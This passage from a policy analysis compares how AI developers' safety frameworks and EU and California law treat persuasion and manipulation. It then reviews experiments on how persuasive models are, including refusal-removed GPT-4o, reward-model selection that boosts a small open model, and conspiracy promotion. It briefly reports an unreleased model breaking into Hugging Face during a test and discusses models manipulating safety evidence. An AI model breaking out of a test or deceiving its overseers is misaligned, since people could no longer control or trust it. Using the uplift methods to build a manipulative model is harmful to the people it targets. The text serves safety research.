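Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that many problems with AI persuasion need a response from society, but he thinks no such response could deal with a model at the old Critical level, and that OpenAI shouldn't leave others to deal with a High model either. He thinks the purpose of a preparedness framework is to measure risks well before they become serious. He also asked o3, whose answer called OpenAI's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. An AI model's opinion is weak evidence about how to regulate AI models, but the recommendation is sensible.

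Mowshowitz's criticism is most convincing on timing. If OpenAI waits until a model is obviously dangerous before developing a test, it will have no earlier results for comparison. His focus on Critical persuasion is less helpful for deciding about present models, because a company could agree that superhuman persuasion would be catastrophic and still doubt that its next model will come close. Making persuasion a research category would be consistent with both views.

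Zach Stein-Perlman was more favorable to the new document as a whole. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he tentatively judged that it had a more sensible structure and reflected clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together. He also welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But he complained that OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

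His praise for the structure suggests a reasonable defense of narrowing the list. A framework that can halt a release needs a clear account of the harm and a test that the company trusts, and adding categories without them could make the whole process less credible. OpenAI similarly argues that a high bar directs attention to the most severe risks, and says its other safety work covers many harms below that bar. This defense supports removing persuasion from the tracked categories but not leaving it out of research, where threat models are normally unfinished.

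Fortune reported that Steven Adler, in a complaint about fine-tuned models, accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall that the company had updated the framework, and pointed out that nobody had strictly required it to. His complaint applies especially to persuasion. Under the beta, OpenAI planned to test versions it had fine-tuned for persuasion. Under version 2, a customer could train a hosted model to be more persuasive, and the framework would not call for a persuasion test before or after.

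Fortune also quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, who said that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". That is a fair description, because the company had moved persuasion out of the process for deciding whether to release a model and into the one for governing how people use it.

### Harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

A year later, OpenAI addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said in it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. One of the four systemic risks in the new document is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the risk from "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

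OpenAI thus excludes persuasion from one framework and includes harmful manipulation in another, but the two have different purposes. The second exists to meet legal requirements and sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its definition of manipulation also explicitly mentions damage to democratic processes, so the harm from a manipulated election does not have to be measured in deaths or financial losses.

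Listing manipulation as a risk has had little effect on how OpenAI tests models. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three listed risks, but not yet for manipulation. OpenAI promises to review the tiers for each risk before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. But it has no tiers for manipulation, so it has no stated level to compare a model with when deciding whether to release it.

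OpenAI's stated reason for its exploratory approach, the novelty of the field, is incomplete. It wrote three tiers for loss of control, with examples, even though it describes most of them as exploratory. It had also written four levels for persuasion in 2023. Those were vague and probably needed replacing, but they show that OpenAI can produce a provisional scale when it wants one.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations on its own service, but not for an open-weight release. Even with hosted models, OpenAI can see from monitoring what people have tried so far, but not how much more persuasive the next model will be or whether it should offer customers fine-tuning.

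### The 2026 rewrite and the Model Spec

OpenAI's problems in the summer of 2026 also showed that monitoring can depend on a good estimate of capability. During a test, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. This was a failure in cybersecurity, and the monitoring covers a model's internal activity, not its customers. But a company that bases its monitoring on how capable a model seems could also underestimate the model's ability to persuade, especially if it doesn't test for it.

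Two events led OpenAI to announce in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework: the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Neither was related to persuasion. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September.

The beta framework gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of running evaluations and updating the scorecard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

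In 2025, the Model Spec took over part of the framework's role in addressing persuasion. The October 2025 version includes principles that OpenAI treats as red lines, and in one of them OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganized the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the red lines had not changed.

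Under the new version, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, but one-sided writing isn't prohibited. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, although the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user seems to want to hear it. This rule is reasonable for a debate student or a lawyer, but it could also let a propagandist get partisan articles by requesting them one at a time.

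CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and said it is exploring new training methods. Even perfect compliance would show only a model's propensity, not its capability. OpenAI can also try to enforce the red line only on its own service.

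## What other developers' frameworks and regulators require

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added it to its own under the name "harmful manipulation". Both companies thought that society could defend itself against much of the harm, but only OpenAI treated that as a reason to leave persuasion out.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

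Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It introduced the one for manipulation in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025. A model reaches this level if its manipulative capabilities are sufficient to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and be of a kind "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The company kept this definition in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026.

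A model that changed people's survey answers but not their later behavior would not meet Google DeepMind's definition. The reference to interactions fits a chatbot better than an operation like CopyCop, whose readers saw finished articles and never talked to a model. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can't stay below the threshold just because a competitor's model is equally manipulative. But the company doesn't name the high-stakes contexts or put a number on "severe scale", which leaves its testers a lot of discretion.

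Google DeepMind labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is "nascent", and says it may change the level substantially. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the addition and said it put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold can still block a release, because Google DeepMind did not exempt it from its rules for accepting risk. The same version of the framework also had exploratory levels for misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), which the company described as illustrative and did exempt.

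Each threshold comes with a recommended level of security for the model's weights. For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 on a scale developed by RAND, an American research institute, and raised this to "2+" in 2026 to add protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company argues against more expensive security on the grounds that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and social defenses are viable. This argument made little difference in practice, since the company recommends the same security level for biological weapons and hacking.

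Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for misalignment, but not for hacking or manipulation, though it may add others later. If a model could help swindlers talk several hundred pensioners out of their savings, the framework would require no special response unless the model was close enough to the critical level to set off an alert.

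### How Google DeepMind accepts risk

Google DeepMind's rules allow the company to release a model that reaches the manipulation threshold if it concludes that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and supports this with a safety case. It must also protect the model's weights adequately.

Refusals can count toward the first condition. Google DeepMind gives the example of tests in which a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks suggest that attackers are unlikely to get around its safeguards. For a hosted model, it is reasonable to assess capability first and credit safeguards afterwards. However, the company doesn't commit to testing a version without refusals. It promises to give models suitable tools, extra computing power and "other augmentations", which might include removing refusals.

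When it assesses the remaining risk, Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that another model adds little risk if equally capable models have few safeguards. Because it considers safeguards too, it doesn't treat a competitor's hosted model as freely available. But it has no rule for adding up the small increases in risk from a series of releases.

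The second condition has an exception for open weights. Google DeepMind can accept less security than it recommends if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", but it doesn't explain how it would compare them. The first condition would still apply, so the company would have to find the remaining risk of harm acceptable. The model's refusals should count for very little in that decision, because Google DeepMind says that releasing weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". The argument for release would have to rest mainly on what other public models already offer.

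Many open-weight models may never reach that stage. The framework applies to models whose general capabilities are near or above those of Google's other models, and the company says only that it "may" check less capable ones. Google's open-weight Gemma models have usually been smaller than its hosted Gemini models. A small model could still be unusually persuasive if someone trained it to persuade, and a test of general capability might not reveal this.

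### Anthropic's two lists of risks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no persuasion threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI.

Anthropic does discuss manipulation as something a model might do on its own initiative. When people rely heavily on an AI system that could carry out sabotage, Anthropic thinks the case that the system is safe will probably include evidence that it lacks "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". It also warns that more advanced systems might manipulate the evidence people use to judge the systems' safety. These passages concern a model's own behavior toward the people around it, so they give Anthropic no reason to measure how useful the model would be to a propagandist.

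Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects. This doesn't quite explain the omission, because Anthropic's examples of catastrophic harm include "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which mass manipulation could conceivably cause without killing anyone.

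Adding persuasion to the policy would also commit Anthropic to less than it once would have. In the February 2026 rewrite, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic could therefore add a persuasion threshold as an industry recommendation without committing to follow it if its competitors don't.

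Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. When it announced the framework in December 2025, it listed the risk categories as hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. In July 2026, it repeated the list and added harmful manipulation. It says it evaluates model capabilities in tiers for these categories. Anthropic therefore assesses manipulation for regulators but leaves it out of the policy that sets out its own view of best practice.

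### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares developers' frameworks in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). For Meta and xAI, it uses documents from July and August 2025, neither of which has a persuasion threshold.

Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's criteria for choosing these risks partly inspired OpenAI's, and persuasion fits both sets poorly because most of its harm builds up slowly. Meta measures capability, and its testers consider how it plans to release the model. That is the right approach for a company that has published the weights of many models, but Meta applies it only to the risks on its list.

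xAI, the developer of Grok, relied much more on propensity. For weapons and other malicious uses, it would deploy a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Using the same method for propaganda, xAI could pass a highly persuasive model that refused 96 of every 100 requests.

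Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025. Both track weapons and offensive hacking. Microsoft also tracks advanced autonomy, and Amazon also tracks automated AI research. Both companies try to find the upper limit of a model's ability in these areas, and neither specifically explains why it leaves out persuasion. Microsoft concentrates on national security and large-scale threats to public safety, and leaves other harms to its wider responsible AI program.

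The French company Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its models, was not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR had collected by 2025. But it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to have a framework and to assess manipulation.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as guidance for developers in general. It includes persuasion and manipulation among the risks that need thresholds. Each risk has a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for an intolerable level. Under the framework, developers assess a model's capability together with who might misuse it and where it will be deployed. Considering deployment lets them treat open weights differently from a hosted service.

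Others in China share this interest in manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese classification of AI risks that lists "cognitive risks" alongside risks to cyberspace, the physical world and ethics.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four specified systemic risks, including harmful manipulation.

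METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that closely follows the code, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The means can be persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, and the targets can be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A model that helped someone manipulate a single defense minister could therefore meet the definition.

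A signatory working from METR's template would take these steps for manipulation:

1. It defines tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached.
2. It estimates when its models might reach the higher tiers.
3. It tests the model with strong elicitation, and considers its propensities and the circumstances of its use, such as the number of users.
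4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards and reassesses if it isn't.

The final step can stop a release, because signatories base their "go/no-go decisions" on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code. The code therefore calls for something close to a blocking threshold for persuasion, but each company writes its own tiers and could set them very high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* appears to fall short of the first step because it has no tiers for manipulation.

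In METR's version of the code, independent evaluators also receive the most capable versions of a model, including those with minimal safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. This gives outsiders a chance to measure latent persuasion capability directly.

Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer whose model poses systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the code's requirement for mitigations along "the entire model lifecycle", which is hard to meet with refusals that anyone who downloads the weights can remove. The code is more lenient about security, and doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights to the full standard if the model is inferior to one that anyone can download. This exception makes sense for general ability, since a thief would gain little, but less so for a model that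 is mediocre overall and exceptionally good at manipulation, unless the developer compares the two models on manipulation specifically.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the part that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign and has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Even for signatories, adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the code's text in an online edition by Zacherl.

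As a result, the published frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI don't reliably show what those companies must now assess. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office but have to publish summaries only where necessary, so a company might have a detailed but unpublished persuasion threshold.

The AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

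The EU AI Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. The ban applies to what a finished product does, so it can't replace an assessment of what a model could do in someone else's product.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

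The law also counts harm only if it results from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A manipulated election therefore doesn't count, and neither does a vaccine scare that a propagandist starts with a model's help, even if it kills thousands of people.

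Persuasion can still matter under this law as a means to another harm. The list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, so a model that ran an enormous fraud on its own could qualify. A model that used persuasion to escape its developer's control could also qualify. But a developer could comply without measuring how well its model changes political opinions.

### The requirements compared

| Body | Document and date | Treatment of persuasion | Quantity measured | Rule for open weights |
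|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Capability, then strength of safeguards | Benefits of release can justify weaker security, but remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No threshold; covers manipulation by a misaligned model | Capability and, for misalignment, propensity | None; treats stolen or modified weights as a threat |
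| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Assessed risk | Capability, in tiers | None described; covers protection of weights |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Absent | Capability in other areas | Testing considers the planned form of release |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No threshold | Mainly propensity | None specific; relies on refusals and filters |
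| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Absent | Capability in other areas | None specific; allows phased release |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Absent | Capability in other areas | None specific; trains models to resist malicious fine-tuning |
| Mistral | EU code, signed 2025 | Must assess it under the code | As the code requires | As the code requires |
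| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Early-warning and intolerable levels | Capability, with likely users and setting | Setting of deployment affects the analysis |
| European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | Mandatory risk for signatories | Capability, with propensity and circumstances of use | No exemption from assessment; lighter security if a better open model exists |
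| California | SB 53, in force January 2026 | Only as a means to a listed harm | Deaths, injuries and property loss | None specific |

### Why the frameworks diverge

Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Maynard, offers an explanation. Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that a risk tends to survive in a company's own framework if it does well on four counts: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that do badly become "orphans", and he calls the gap between a company's list and its regulators' list the "safety differential". (He rewrote the paper from a draft produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies he studied.)

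OpenAI and Anthropic fit this account well. Both leave persuasion out of the framework they chose for themselves and include manipulation in the one they wrote for regulators. Maynard attributes manipulation's return at OpenAI to regulators in California and the EU, but the influence probably came mostly from Europe, because California's definition hardly covers manipulation. Anthropic's list omitted manipulation in December 2025, when the company was preparing for the California law, but included it the following July, shortly before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. This timing also suggests European influence but doesn't establish it, since Anthropic didn't explain the change.

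Google DeepMind's decision is harder to explain, because it put manipulation in its main framework even though it considered the research immature and the harm relatively slow. It did so about two months after the EU published the code, and used the code's name for the risk, so regulation may have influenced its decision too. But OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same code and kept manipulation out of their main frameworks. Measurement problems and slow harm evidently do not prevent a company from including the risk.

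Anthropic's policy also gives reason to doubt how much measurability matters. The company admits that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed its thresholds, but it still has a threshold for misaligned AI. It seems willing to accept poor measurement when it considers the possible harm serious enough.

That makes severity the more convincing part of Maynard's explanation, although it applies to governments as well as companies. California's legislators excluded most persuasion by counting deaths and property losses. The legislation Anthropic (2026) proposed in June covers only harms that are "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled" by frontier AI in the near term. If lawmakers adopted that standard, a company could leave persuasion out of its legal framework for much the same reasons it left it out of its voluntary one, and the safety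 differential would disappear even though no one had assessed the risk.

Whether these companies left persuasion out for competitive reasons is the hardest part to test. Anthropic says competition limits what it can commit to, but it is referring to safeguards in general. None of the companies says it left persuasion out because a threshold might delay a profitable model, and one that had done so would be unlikely to say so publicly.

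## Experiments on people: how persuasive models are and what training adds

Google DeepMind and OpenAI defend their tentative treatment of manipulation partly by saying that the research is new. Ordinary persuasion is better understood, because researchers have tested it in randomized experiments with tens of thousands of people.

In most of these experiments, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, have a text conversation with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare the average change, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of people who talked to a model about something else. They mostly use models as developers release them, with trained restraint in place. If a model follows the instructions anyway, its score is a lower bound on its latent persuasion capability, but if it refuses, the score measures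 only its propensity to persuade.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with the strongest human persuaders they could recruit. They paired 6,923 online participants with either a model or a person, without telling them which. In three of their four experiments, the persuader argued for a British policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

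The human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models were still more persuasive, raising agreement by about 13 points.

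| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments, and nobody scored above the models' average.

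The models' lead seems to come from how much information they can supply. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. An operator would have no reason to impose such a limit, so the full lead is what matters for a risk assessment. The lead might be smaller where a 300-word reply would look strange, such as in text messages.

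These models would have been hard to place on OpenAI's 2023 scale. They are clearly more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, the scale's benchmark for Medium, but beating debaters by about five points in a private chat doesn't make a model a "country-wide change agent", the standard for High. OpenAI could arguably have rated all of them Medium and released them, even though they beat every group of experts in the experiments.

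The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. Donations are better evidence of influence than survey answers, but people may give away a small bonus more readily than their own savings, and the canvassers might have done better face to face.

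*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with campaign advertising. In the first experiment, with 12,988 participants, talking to a model increased support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement of up to a minute. The conversations took longer than the advertisement, so the models did not necessarily make better arguments, but a campaign choosing between the two would care about the total effect.

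Chen and colleagues also checked for refusals and found that models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argued their assigned side in every conversation. In the earlier worked example's terms, *r*, the chance of getting past a model's restraint, was 1 for these requests, even though the companies hosted the models. Someone running an influence campaign would not have had to remove any restraint to get ordinary political arguments.

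### What prompting, scale and training add

If hosted models are already this persuasive, a developer considering an open-weight release also needs to know how much more persuasive other people could make the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the possible sources of persuasive ability by testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points.

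| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Reward model added to an open-weight model | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to a closed model | 0.6 |
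| Fine-tuning an open-weight model on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The biggest difference in persuasiveness was between two versions of GPT-4o, and it was slightly larger than the gain the researchers would expect from 100 times as much computing power. The two versions are probably the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage and doesn't disclose how. A routine update can therefore affect persuasiveness more than a large increase in model size, and a developer that tests only the first version could miss the change.

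A reward model is a separate model that scores another model's output. In this experiment, the score predicted how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. The persuading model drafted several replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

With this addition, the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 8.6. The 6-point figure is for a chat version the researchers trained themselves, so Meta's own chat version might have scored differently.

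A developer that withheld the weights of any model with an effect above 8 points would have released this one, and someone else could then have raised its effect above the limit. Removing refusals before the test would not have revealed this risk, because the extra 3 points came from something that wasn't in the released model. To account for this risk, the developer would have had to try to make the model more persuasive, or set the limit low enough to leave a margin. The result also supports the concern that Google DeepMind could miss a small but persuasive model by focusing on general capability.

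Keeping a model's weights private does not completely prevent this kind of improvement. The reward model selects from finished replies and doesn't change the model that writes them, so the researchers could use it with closed models too. It helped those models less, possibly because their replies were more alike and left less to choose from. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so a company that offers fine-tuning could help make a competitor's open model more persuasive. But the open model's operator would have to send in each conversation for scoring, which would give the company a chance to notice and close the account.

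The method took little computing power, but it required tens of thousands of conversations in which the researchers knew how much each person's opinion had changed. Few propagandists could collect those. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, doesn't let its researchers share most transcripts from the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. This protection would weaken if anyone published such data or a finished reward model.

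Evidence on ordinary fine-tuning is mixed. It made no clear difference in the 2025 experiments, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that it helped. In that study, 835 people read short texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning a small open model on persuasive writing increased its effect on readers' attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations compared with the same model before that step, and a further kind of training added no detectable effect. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and because they found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the larger studies.

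A prompt's effect also varies by model. Chen and colleagues reused the 2025 prompt that told models to rely on information. It made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. A developer that tested GPT-4.1 with only that prompt, because it had worked best elsewhere, would have underestimated the model's persuasive effect by about a quarter.

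### The trade-off with accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of claims across all the models as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the software rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model also lowered accuracy, though only by about 2 percentage points for the open-weight models.

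Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would change opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations would be inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It is more likely that models make false claims because they run out of solid facts when they try to fit in as many claims as possible.

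In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. A developer could start measuring harmful manipulation by counting false claims, although this would miss true claims used to mislead.

### Persuasion with refusals removed

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring latent persuasion capability on people, because it tests both a standard model and a version without its refusals. The researchers asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In most of the experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence.

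The unrestricted model was a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had fine-tuned to refuse as little as possible.

| Model arguing for the conspiracy theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without refusals | 97% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 |
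| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

The two versions of GPT-4o that could invent evidence persuaded people about equally well. The difference between them could have been due to chance, although the data are also compatible with an advantage of almost 4 points for the unrestricted version. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and only afterwards decided to compare them, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single randomized experiment.

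The results were similar mainly because standard GPT-4o hardly ever refused. Any restraint OpenAI had trained into it did not cover this task, so fine-tuning had almost nothing to remove. A risk assessment that counted the model's refusals as protection would have been wrong even for the hosted version. But because refusals were so rare, the comparison cannot show how much persuasive ability strong restraint might hide.

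When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and people ended up believing the theory less. This strong restraint would be valuable protection in a hosted model. The result also shows that GPT-5.2 was good at changing minds and that its training had affected which side it would argue for. Costello and colleagues did not test a version of GPT-5.2 without this restraint, so their work does not show how well it could promote a false theory. The other three models in the experiment could move people about equally far in either direction, which gives some reason to expect that GPT-5.2 would do well.

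If OpenAI published the weights of a model like GPT-5.2, the score of −14 would be a very poor guide to what a propagandist could do with it. Testing without refusals matters most in this case, which these experiments don't cover.

GPT-5.2's behavior also qualifies the argument that a model can't refuse harmful persuasion without refusing ordinary writing. A model can easily tell from the conversation alone that it is being asked to promote a conspiracy theory, but not that a request for an argument against raising the minimum wage comes from a covert network.

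Requiring accuracy is another possible restraint. When standard GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it sometimes argued against the conspiracy theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as before. It remained somewhat persuasive by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion. However, this limit was a written instruction, and an operator who controls the instructions could leave it out.

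The effects were easy to reverse. After the conversation, another model corrected the false claims, and participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start. That supports OpenAI's view that society can remedy some of the harm from persuasion, but the researchers gave everyone who had been misled a detailed correction within minutes, and a propagandist's audience might never see one.

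The conversations also had less effect on what people would say in public than on what they believed. In the experiment with the four newest models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to the model. Arguments for a conspiracy theory had little effect on their willingness to share posts supporting it, even with the models that had changed their beliefs by 16 points or more. A campaign that relied on converts to spread its message might therefore achieve less than those figures suggest.

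### Opinions and actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and tested whether models could persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to the model increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

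The conditions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Supplying information worked best for changing opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it worked worst for getting signatures. The models affected signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, and opinions mostly among people who didn't.

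The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the large increase in signing. The study compared few conditions, and all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Still, the result affects what a persuasion threshold should measure. A developer that measured only changes in opinion might underrate a model that is unusually good at getting sympathetic people to vote or protest, an ability that could matter as much in an election as changing minds. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to both beliefs and behavior, and the company's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers both.

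### Paid attention and fading effects

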